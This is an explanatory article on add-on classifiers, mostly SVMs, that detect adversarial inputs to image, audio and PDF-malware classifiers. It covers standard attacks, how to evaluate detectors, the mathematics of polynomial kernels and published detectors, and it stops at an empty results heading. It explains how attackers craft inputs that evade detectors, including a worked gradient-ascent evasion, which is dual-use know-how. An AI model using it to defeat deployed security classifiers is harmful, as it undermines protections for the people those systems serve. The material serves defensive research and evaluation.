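# Add-on classifiers for detecting adversarial inputs to deep networks

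## What an add-on detector is and how it is tested

A deep neural network that classifies images passes the pixel values through a stack of layers and outputs a score for each class. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes the network pick the wrong class. An add-on detector is a second classifier that labels each input clean or adversarial, usually without any change to the network itself. Its input may be the pixels, the activations (the values that the network's layers compute for that image) or the final class scores. The detector is often a support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points.

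How well a detector works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, and evaded all ten with attacks designed with the detector in mind. Six of the ten did markedly worse than originally reported even against attacks that didn't take the detector into account. These results are now old and come from small networks and small images, and many newer detectors have been proposed since.

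The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They started with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added faint noise that changed each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two images look the same to a person.

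Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. Take a single unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker changes every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, each change increases the sum, which grows by $\epsilon m n$ in total, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so at $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum grows by about $1{,}054m$. Deep networks are not linear, but their usual building blocks behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train.

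Distortion is the size of the change, and the number depends on how one measures it. Two measures dominate. With $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference between the attacked image and the original,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. A third measure, L0, counts the altered pixels. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.1 and an L2 distortion of 2.8. Flipping one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. The first change is therefore ten times smaller than the second in L-infinity but nearly three times larger in L2, so an attack budget (the largest change allowed, usually written $\epsilon$)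 means little unless the measure is stated. Neither measure matches human perception perfectly.

### The standard attacks

Seven attacks recur in the work on detectors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one behind the panda. It computes the gradient of the loss $J$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

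$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. In 2014, one such step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised a simple MNIST classifier's error rate to 99.9%. FGSM is now considered a weak attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes later work showing that FGSM understates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case.

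The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ in place of one large one. It recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result so that no pixel strays more than $\epsilon$ from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does much the same from a random starting point inside the budget, often with several restarts:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

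The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues presented PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They observed that runs from many random starts end at similarly high losses, and took this as a sign that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

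Papernot and colleagues described the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA tries to alter few pixels and puts less weight on how much each one changes. It uses derivatives to rank pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others, changes the most useful ones, and repeats until the label flips or too many pixels have changed. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary. It has to repeat this calculation because the network is not actually linear. DeepFool's changes are smaller than FGSM's for the same success rate.

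The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) turns the whole problem into one minimisation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $t$ is the class the attacker wants and $Z$ gives the logits, the network's class scores before it turns them into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls until class $t$ leads its nearest rival by a margin of $\kappa$, and then stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$ the network only just misclassifies the image; a larger $\kappa$ buys a confident mistake at the price of more distortion. A binary search sets the constant $c$: too small and the label never changes, too large and the image drifts further than it needs to.

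Carlini and Wagner built this attack to test defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network to resist adversarial examples. The designers of distillation reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on 100% of images. The defence had stopped existing attacks without removing the adversarial examples, and a detector that catches existing attacks can likewise miss new ones.

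All six attacks so far use gradients, so the attacker needs either the network's parameters or a substitute model trained to imitate it. The boundary attack needs only the final label. As described by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, it starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original, keeping a random step only if the label stays wrong. For ResNet-50, a common network for photographs, they report a median squared distortion per input value of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for C&W and $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ for FGSM. The attack works with any yes-or-no criterion, smooth or not, so an attacker can require both a wrong label and no alarm from the detector.

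### The recipe

Most add-on detectors come out of some version of the following procedure.

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its answers no longer change.
2. Run one or more attacks on its training images and keep the attacked copies that it misclassifies.
3. Pass the clean images and the attacked copies through the network and record the chosen features, whether pixels, activations or class scores.
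4. Train a binary classifier on those features, with clean images in one class and attacked copies in the other.
5. Choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, score some clean images that played no part in the training, and place the threshold so that only that share of them lies above it. With 10,000 such images and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score.
6. In use, reject every input that scores above the threshold and let the network answer the rest.

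*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes supervised detectors, which learn from attacked images as above, from unsupervised ones, which learn only what clean inputs look like and flag inputs that differ. The weakness of a supervised detector is that it is trained only on the attacks its designer thought to run in the second step.

Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that researchers had turned to detection because no defence classified adversarial examples correctly. A network that did so would not need a detector. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried to achieve correct classification with adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training set. It reduced their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.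 Later versions used PGD, and adversarial training remains a common way to make networks more robust.

A detector also avoids the need to retrain the network, which matters if the network was expensive to train or came from somebody else. Because the network stays frozen, every clean input that the detector accepts gets the same answer as before. The only clean inputs affected are those the detector wrongly rejects.

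### Three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, test each detector against three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the network without knowing that there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker usually trains a substitute detector on similar data, uses full access to the substitute to craft adversarial examples that evade it, and relies on those examples to evade the real detector too. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another, a property called transferability.

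The limited-knowledge test comes last because it adds information only when a detector has passed the test against an unaware attacker and failed the one against a perfect-knowledge attacker. A detector that misses a strong attack from someone unaware of it has already failed, and one that withstands a perfect-knowledge attacker should also withstand a less informed one. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" can be confusing because authors use them for knowledge of either the network or the detector. An attacker may have every parameter of the network and still know nothing about the detector.

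An adaptive attack is one designed with the detector in mind. The same image must both fool the network and pass the detector, and the attacker typically looks for such an image by minimising one function that covers both goals. An image that does only one is no use to the attacker, so a detector's score should count only attacked images that the network misclassifies. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images and the network's label doesn't change for 400 of them. If the detector flags all 400, and 300 of the 600 that worked, it scores 70% over the whole set but misses half of the successful attacks. Counting failed attacks can also make a detector look worse than it is. Changing an image to get it past the detector may undo the misclassification, and a tester who counts every unflagged image as a success for the attacker would wrongly include it.

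The choice of attack matters just as much. Carlini and Wagner warn against testing only with FGSM and JSMA, because most defences that detect those two fail against stronger attacks. Results can also depend on the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacked MNIST digits have unusually large weights on the last principal components, which account for almost none of the variation among clean digits. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the finding and traced it to the border pixels. These are nearly always zero in MNIST because the digits are centred, but the attacks had altered them. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An attacker might avoid detection on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

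### Scores and false alarms

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every adversarial input scores higher than every clean one.

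The AUC is convenient for comparisons, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose a detector scores every attacked image above 95% of the clean images and below the remaining 5%. Its AUC is 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detects no attacks. Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and preferably the whole curve. Accuracy alone is even worse, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be a useful one that never raises a false alarm or a useless one that flags many clean images.

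Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high, because attacks are rare in most settings. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 clean inputs. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate then raises 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Even if the detection rate stayed at 95%, cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise that share to only about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1%, and a threshold that strict will normally miss more attacks.

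## How a polynomial-kernel SVM separates attacked inputs from clean ones

The designer of a detector records features for clean images and for their attacked copies, then trains an SVM to draw a boundary between the two groups. An SVM has only a few settings, and the most important is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. A linear kernel produces a flat boundary, while a polynomial kernel can produce a curved one because it lets the SVM use products of features as well as the features themselves.

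### The margin and the decision function

Clean training examples have the label $y = +1$, and attacked ones have $y = -1$. A linear SVM gives a feature vector $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$, where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training, and a positive score means "clean". Many boundaries may separate the two classes, and the SVM uses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, because a wide margin generally means fewer errors on new data.

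In practice the two classes usually overlap, and no flat boundary gets every example right. The usual remedy is a soft margin, which tolerates some violations at a price. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the training problem as

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

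The margin equals $1/\|w\|$, so making the first term small makes the margin wide. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how badly example $i$ violates the margin. It is zero for an example on or outside the margin, between 0 and 1 for one inside the margin but still on the correct side of the decision boundary, and above 1 for one on the wrong side. The constant $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalized. A large $C$ pushes training toward fitting nearly every label, including wrong ones, while a small $C$ allows more errors in return for a wider margin.

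The solution has a convenient form. The weights are a sum over training examples, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, in which each $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$, so no single example can count for more than $C$. Examples that lie well outside the margin get $\alpha_i = 0$ and drop out. The rest are the support vectors. Substituting the sum into the score leaves only dot products between $x$ and the support vectors, and replacing each dot product with a kernel $k$ gives the general decision function:

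$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$$

A detector flags an input when $g(x)$ falls below a threshold, which is zero unless the designer adjusts it to meet a target false-alarm rate.

### What a polynomial kernel adds

Three kernels cover nearly all of the SVM detectors in the literature:

$$k_{\text{lin}}(x,z) = x \cdot z, \qquad k_{\text{poly}}(x,z) = (\gamma\, x \cdot z + r)^d, \qquad k_{\text{RBF}}(x,z) = \exp(-\gamma\|x-z\|^2)$$

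The RBF (radial basis function) kernel equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so an RBF SVM in effect takes a weighted vote among nearby support vectors. The polynomial kernel has a degree $d$, a scale $\gamma$ and a constant $r$. Expanding it for two features, with $d = 2$ and $\gamma = r = 1$, gives

$$(x \cdot z + 1)^2 = 1 + 2x_1z_1 + 2x_2z_2 + x_1^2z_1^2 + 2x_1x_2z_1z_2 + x_2^2z_2^2.$$

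For two activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, the polynomial kernel $(1 + x \cdot z)^2$ is the dot product of the vector $(1, \sqrt{2}x_1, \sqrt{2}x_2, x_1^2, \sqrt{2}x_1x_2, x_2^2)$ with the same vector computed from $z$. A polynomial SVM is therefore a linear SVM on a longer list of features, which includes the product $x_1x_2$. This product helps when neither activation alone distinguishes clean images from attacked ones. Suppose the two activations usually have the same sign on clean images and opposite signs on attacked ones. Their product is then usually positive on clean images and negative on attacked ones, so the SVM can use it to separate them.

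Increasing the constant $r$ gives more weight to products of fewer than $d$ factors, and with $r = 0$ only products of exactly $d$ factors remain. If $r = 0$ and $d$ is even, the detector can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$.

The list of products grows very quickly. With $n$ features and degree $d$ there are $\binom{n+d}{d}$ monomials, counting the constant. ResNet-18, a small image network, has 512 values in its second-to-last layer. At degree 2 these give 131,841 monomials, and at degree 3 they give

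$$\binom{515}{3} = \frac{515 \cdot 514 \cdot 513}{6} = 22{,}632{,}705.$$

The SVM can be used without computing this list explicitly. Each kernel value takes 512 multiplications, a sum and a cube. But $g$ has one term for each support vector, so a detector with 5,000 support vectors needs about 2.6 million multiplications per input. A linear SVM needs only 512, because its support vectors can be combined into one weight vector beforehand.

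Overfitting is the more serious worry. With 20,000 training examples and 22.6 million monomials, some boundary will usually fit the training set perfectly, and one probably would even if the labels were shuffled. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the detector has learned anything about attacks. The wide margin and a moderate $C$ reduce overfitting to some extent, but checking whether this has worked requires data not used in training.

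Scaling matters more for a polynomial kernel than for a linear one. If one activation reaches 100 and the others stay below 1, the large one can add 10,000 to a dot product while each of the others adds less than 1, and cubing the result widens the gap. The usual precaution is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using only the training data to compute both. Even then, the dot product grows with the number of features. A typical vector of 512 standardised features has a dot product of about 512 with itself, which cubes to about 134 million. Setting $\gamma = 1/512$ brings that dot product back to about 1 before the kernel applies the exponent.

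Designers choose the settings by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate. Trying degrees 1 to 3 with five values of $\gamma$, five of $C$ and two of $r$ makes 150 combinations and 750 training runs. An image and its attacked copy should stay in the same part, or the SVM will be tested on near-duplicates of its training data. It also helps to leave one whole attack out of training at a time and test on it, because a high-degree boundary may fit the patterns FGSM produces too closely and fail to detect C&W. The search should include degree 1 as a baseline, because if it does as well as degree 3, the products of features add only a risk of overfitting.

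### Four points that no line can separate

Suppose the clean points are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the attacked points are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No line separates the two classes. If $w \cdot x + b$ were positive at both clean points, adding the two scores would give $2b > 0$, because the $w \cdot x$ terms cancel. If it were also negative at both attacked points, adding those scores would give $2b < 0$, a contradiction.

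The kernel $(x \cdot z)^2$ does the job. It equals 4 for any two points of the same class, including a point with itself, and 0 for any two points of different classes. Put $\alpha_i = 1/8$ for all four points and $b = 0$. The decision function is then

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{8}\left[2(x_1+x_2)^2 - 2(x_1-x_2)^2\right] = x_1x_2.$$

Both clean points score $+1$ and both attacked points score $-1$, so all four lie on the margin and are support vectors. The boundary consists of the two axes, so the SVM passes inputs whose features have the same sign and flags those with opposite signs.

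Now attack it. An attacker who knows $g$ can raise the score by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in the direction where $g$ increases fastest. The gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$. Take an attacked input with features $(1,-0.5)$, which scores $-0.5$, and a step size of 0.5:

1. The gradient at $(1,-0.5)$ is $(-0.5, 1)$, so the first step leads to $(0.75, 0)$, exactly on the boundary.
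2. The gradient there is $(0, 0.75)$, so the second step leads to $(0.75, 0.375)$.
3. This point scores 0.28, and the detector passes it as clean.

The same procedure fails when it starts from $(1,-1)$. The gradient there is $(-1,1)$, which points toward the origin, and each step halves the remaining distance. The scores go $-1$, $-0.25$, $-0.0625$ and stay negative, while the gradient shrinks. A tester who saw only this run might report that the detector had withstood a perfect-knowledge attack. Yet the point $(1, 0.01)$ passes the detector and is only 1.01 units from the start, closer than the origin, which is 1.41 units away.

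The attack fails because of a coincidence in its starting point. From $(1,-0.99)$, the ascent drifts away from the diagonal and crosses the boundary on the fifth step. This is a good reason to restart an attack from several random points, as PGD does, before drawing conclusions from its failure.

### Gradients of the kernels

The attack on the four points carries over to any kernel that has a gradient. Biggio and colleagues work out the three common cases. Differentiating the decision function gives $\nabla g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \nabla_x k(x, x_i)$, with

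$$\nabla_x k_{\text{lin}} = x_i, \qquad \nabla_x k_{\text{poly}} = d\,\gamma\,(\gamma\, x \cdot x_i + r)^{d-1} x_i, \qquad \nabla_x k_{\text{RBF}} = -2\gamma\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}(x - x_i).$$

Their polynomial kernel has no separate scale, so $\gamma = 1$. For a linear SVM the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so an attacker needs to compute it only once, but for the polynomial kernel the gradient's direction depends on the input. In the example at $(1,-0.5)$, the two clean support vectors together contribute $(2,2)$ and the two attacked ones contribute $(6,-6)$. Subtracting the attacked contribution from the clean one and dividing by 8 gives $(-0.5, 1)$, as before.

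The polynomial and RBF kernels behave very differently far from the training data. At $(10,10)$ the polynomial detector gives a score of 100, a hundred times what it gives a real clean example, although the point does not resemble one. An RBF SVM trained on the same four points with $\gamma = 1$ has every $\alpha$ at about 1.04. Its score at $(10,10)$ is about $5 \times 10^{-71}$, and its gradient is not much larger. Single-precision arithmetic rounds both to zero, so a gradient attack that starts there cannot move.

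Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 makes the RBF detector reject $(10,10)$ while still accepting both clean points, which score 1. No threshold that accepts the clean points would make this polynomial detector reject $(10,10)$. Far from all data, an RBF score approaches the offset $b$, so the designer can reject unfamiliar inputs by setting the threshold above $b$. A polynomial score usually keeps growing in magnitude, and its sign depends on the direction. Whether any image within the attacker's perturbation limit produces such extreme features depends on the network.

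A real attacker changes pixels and reaches the features only through the network. Write $h(u)$ for the features that the network computes from an image $u$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_u\, g(h(u)) = J_h(u)^{\top}\, \nabla g(h(u)),$$

where the matrix $J_h(u)$ holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. For 512 features and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it has 77 million entries, but backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary network training, finds the product without storing the matrix. Adding an SVM to a network therefore puts hardly any computational obstacle in the way of a perfect-knowledge attacker. The attacker adds this gradient to the one that keeps the network's label wrong, and follows the sum.

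### Evasion experiments on kernel SVMs

Security researchers were attacking SVMs this way before adversarial images became a large field. The main source is Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. There the SVM was the whole system rather than an add-on detector, and its task was to detect PDF files that carry malware. The set-up is similar enough to be informative, since the attacker must get a malicious input past an SVM without changing it too much. The signs are reversed, with malicious files positive, so the attacker tries to lower $g$.

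The features were counts of about 100 structural keywords, with each count capped at 100. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker increase counts but not decrease them. They varied the maximum number of added keywords from 0 to 50. They split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files at random into halves for training and testing, and averaged the results over five splits. They set each classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5% and measured the share of malicious files classified as harmless.

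The attack takes fixed-length steps down the gradient of $g$, projecting back into the budget as in PGD, and stops when progress becomes negligible. It continues past the boundary to the most confident mistake the budget allows, because a file that only just passes would fail if the defender tightened the threshold a little.

Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear SVM, whatever the value of $C$. Because a linear gradient is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually `/Linearized`, and moved to the next-best one if the first reached its cap. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, but the attack still worked, and changing $C$ from 1 to 0.1 or 100 made no significant difference. An attacker who did not know the trained classifier did only slightly worse, using a substitute trained on 100 files labeled by querying the real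 classifier, which had been trained on five times as many.

Small neural networks seemed much more robust than either SVM, but Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions in the score. A sigmoid keeps their network's output $g$ between 0 and 1, so by the chain rule the gradient includes a factor $g(1-g)$, which is about 0.001 at $g = 0.999$. For most malicious files, the descent stalled after a few steps, much as the ascent from $(1,-1)$ stalls at the origin.

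To get past flat regions they added a second term to the attacker's objective, which rewards resemblance to known harmless files:

$$\min_x\; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{harmless}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

$x^0$ is the original malicious file, $n$ is the number of harmless files in the sum, $h$ sets how close a file must be to count as near, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term, which Biggio and colleagues call mimicry. The term pulls the search towards places where harmless files are common and where $g$ is likely to be low. Its effect depended on the classifier. It hurt the attacker against the linear SVM, because the path was less direct and needed more keywords. Against the RBF SVM with $\gamma = 1$, an attacker with perfect knowledge succeeded significantly more often with the term than without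 it, but Biggio and colleagues report no significant gain for an attacker who worked from a substitute. The term was essential against the neural networks, because descent alone often could not begin.

They also illustrated mimicry on MNIST digits, using a linear SVM trained on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s. Without the mimicry term, the SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7 even though the image looked only faintly like one. Adding the term made the image look like a blend of the two digits.

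These experiments are more than a decade old, and the classifiers were tiny by present standards. Linear SVMs were the weakest against plain gradient descent and neural networks the strongest, but this ranking partly reflects how easy each classifier's score is to descend, which is different from how many evasive inputs exist. An example in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* illustrates this for a single kernel.

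In a 2017 paper, gradient descent moves two target points to the decision boundary of an RBF SVM with $\gamma = 10^2$. With $\gamma = 10^4$, the same points either move away from the boundary or need far more steps to reach it.

The RBF gradient suggests why. At a distance of 0.1 from a support vector, the exponential factor is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ for $\gamma = 10^2$ and $e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$ for $\gamma = 10^4$. With the larger $\gamma$, the gradient's direction depends almost entirely on the nearest support vector. If that vector belongs to the attacker's own class, the attack moves away from it, regardless of where that leads. *SafetyNet* (2017), by Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, deliberately uses this near-absence of gradient in an RBF detector.

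Biggio and colleagues derive the gradient for the polynomial kernel but report evasion results only for the linear and RBF kernels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares linear, polynomial and RBF SVMs as image classifiers, and treats the degree of the polynomial and the width of the RBF kernel as two ways of controlling the flexibility of the boundary. On what it describes as a relatively easy task, an RBF SVM with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ was both accurate and highly robust, so greater flexibility did not have to reduce robustness there. But a result from an easy task with clean training data is weak evidence of how a detector would handle attacks its designer never ran.

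*An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) provides a more direct test. It attacks all three kernels with a method that solves for the perturbation accurately, where earlier methods approximated it. The method's fooling rate can reach 100%. Changing the parameters of the polynomial or RBF kernel produced very different perturbations, so a designer can't assume that an attack tuned to one setting is a fair test of another. These results give no evidence that a polynomial kernel protects an SVM from an attacker who knows it.

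Defenders have also tried adversarial training on SVMs, which means finding the most damaging change to each training example and fitting the SVM to the changed examples. According to *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021), earlier work had done this only for linear SVMs. Its method extends adversarial training to kernel SVMs and finds the most damaging changes with a formula instead of an iterative search. Biggio and colleagues had suggested something similar, along with a boundary that encloses the legitimate class tightly, so that an attacker has to imitate legitimate inputs to pass. They expected either change to cause some extra false alarms.

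### Published detectors

There is little evidence on polynomial kernels in add-on detectors. No published comparison appears to vary only the kernel (linear, polynomial or RBF) while keeping the features, attacks and data fixed. The closest is a remark by Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020), that linear SVMs generalised better in high dimensions than SVMs with other kernels.

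*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector based on the observation that a recording altered to fool one speech recogniser rarely fools another. The detector runs DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the recogniser it protects, alongside up to three others: DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. It converts each transcript into a phonetic code, so that words that sound alike count as alike, and computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and each of the others. Using only these similarities as features, an SVM with a polynomial kernel of degree 3 labels the recording as adversarial or clean.

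The test data were 2,400 ordinary recordings and 2,400 attacked ones. Of the attacked recordings, 1,800 were made with full access to DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and 600 without it. The experimenters compared the SVM with two other classifiers, $k$-nearest neighbours (a vote among the ten most similar training examples) and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). The accuracies, averaged over five-fold cross-validation, were as follows.

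| Recognisers compared with DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | SVM, degree 3 | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 99.36% | 99.31% |
| Google Cloud Speech | 98.92% | 98.35% | 98.04% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 99.71% | 99.65% | 99.54% |
| All three | 99.88% | 99.86% | 99.84% |

With all three features, the SVM's false positive rate was 0.04%. It did slightly better than the other classifiers throughout, but the kernel contributed little. The accuracy comes from the features, which already separate the two classes almost completely. The first three rows each use a single feature, and a cubic in one variable changes sign at most three times, so the boundary is at most three cut-off points on a line. A plain threshold on that one similarity, set for a false positive rate below 5%, caught at least 99.83% of the attacks. Even with three features, a cubic has only 20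 monomials.

The same experiments show how a boundary can fail on attacks unlike those in its training set. No method existed for making recordings that fool several recognisers at once, so the experimenters simulated the feature vectors such recordings would produce, with high similarity for each fooled recogniser and low similarity for the rest. An SVM trained on simulated attacks against DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google detected only 16.04% of those that fooled both versions of DeepSpeech and Amazon. Training on every combination that fools two of the three extra recognisers brought accuracy to 97.22%, with 3.47% false positives. A recording that fooled all four would produce the same similarities as an ordinary recording, so no kernel could separate the two. These are 2018 results on early recognisers, and neither audio attack was designed to evade the detector.

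Face recognition offers a detector with more features, though not a clear answer about kernels. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the activations of each layer of a face network over 40,000 undistorted photographs. For a new image they measured how far each layer's activations $a$ lie from that layer's average $\mu$, using the Canberra distance:

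$$\sum_z \frac{|a_z - \mu_z|}{|a_z| + |\mu_z|}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so one large activation can't dominate the sum. VGG-Face, one of their two networks, has 20 intermediate layers, so each image has 20 features. They trained an SVM on 10,000 distorted and 10,000 undistorted faces and chose its settings by grid search, but they don't name the kernel.

The detector for VGG-Face was between 99.7% and 99.9% accurate on five kinds of distortion in photographs from a separate database, PaSC, and between 84.4% and 86.8% accurate on a second database, MEDS. The single most useful distance provided most of this accuracy, averaging 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS, compared with 99.8% and 85.4% for all 20 distances. The distortions in these averages were crude, such as black grid lines or a band across the eyes. Goswami and colleagues also tested DeepFool and found its fainter changes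 harder to detect on MEDS, where they had little effect on recognition.

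## SVMs on internal activations: a linear cascade and SafetyNet

Goswami and colleagues summarised each layer of a face network by a single distance. Two other early detectors keep more information from inside the network and classify it with SVMs. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) computes simple statistics from the convolutional layers and passes them to a series of linear SVMs. *SafetyNet*, by Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, turns activations from late layers into discrete codes and passes them to an SVM with a narrow RBF kernel, partly so that an attacker has no gradient to follow. Both detectors performed well in their designers' tests but much worse in independent ones. These results date from 2016 to 2018 and concern networks that are now old.

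### Statistics from convolutional layers

Li and Li first ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, on activations from a late layer of a VGG network, a standard image classifier of the time. The activations came from 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 4,000 attacked copies. The attacked images were mixed in with the clean ones along the first two directions, but some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean along the last directions, where clean images hardly vary.

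A classifier built on these last directions was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li dropped it. These directions have almost no effect on the network's label, so an attacker who knew about the classifier could remove the traces of the attack from them, and the network would still misclassify the input.

They turned to the convolutional layers instead. A convolutional layer slides $K$ small filters across the image and outputs $K$ values at every position. Li and Li treat these outputs as a sample of $K$-dimensional points, one for each position, so even a single image gives a whole distribution to measure. For each of the $K$ dimensions they record the minimum, the maximum, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and a normalised PCA coefficient. To get the coefficient, they first compute the mean output $e$, the principal directions $w_k$ and the standard deviation $s_k$ along each direction,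 all from clean images. An image with output $v_p$ at position $p$, out of $n$ positions, then has the coefficient

$$x_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{|w_k \cdot (v_p - e)|}{s_k}.$$

A low value means the image varies less than usual along direction $k$. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, so six numbers per dimension give 384 features. In the first layer of AlexNet, attacked images had smaller extreme values than clean ones. Li and Li suggest that the attack works partly by weakening the strongest responses to the original image.

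The first linear SVM uses the features of the first convolutional layer. The next SVM adds the features of the second layer, and so on. An image leaves the cascade as soon as any stage classifies it as clean, so the cascade flags an image only if every stage flags it. This saves computation because most clean images are easy to recognise. In early experiments on VGG, the first stage alone let through more than 80% of clean images and no attacked ones.

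If $f_i$ and $t_i$ are the shares of clean and attacked images that stage $i$ flags, counting only the images that reach it, the rates for the whole cascade are

$$F = \prod_i f_i, \qquad T = \prod_i t_i.$$

Each extra stage lowers both the false positive rate and the detection rate. Li and Li therefore set each stage's threshold to retain 97% of attacked images on AlexNet and 98% on VGG-16. The losses compound across stages, so five stages at 97% keep 86% of the attacked images, and nine stages at 98% keep 83%.

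### Results on ImageNet

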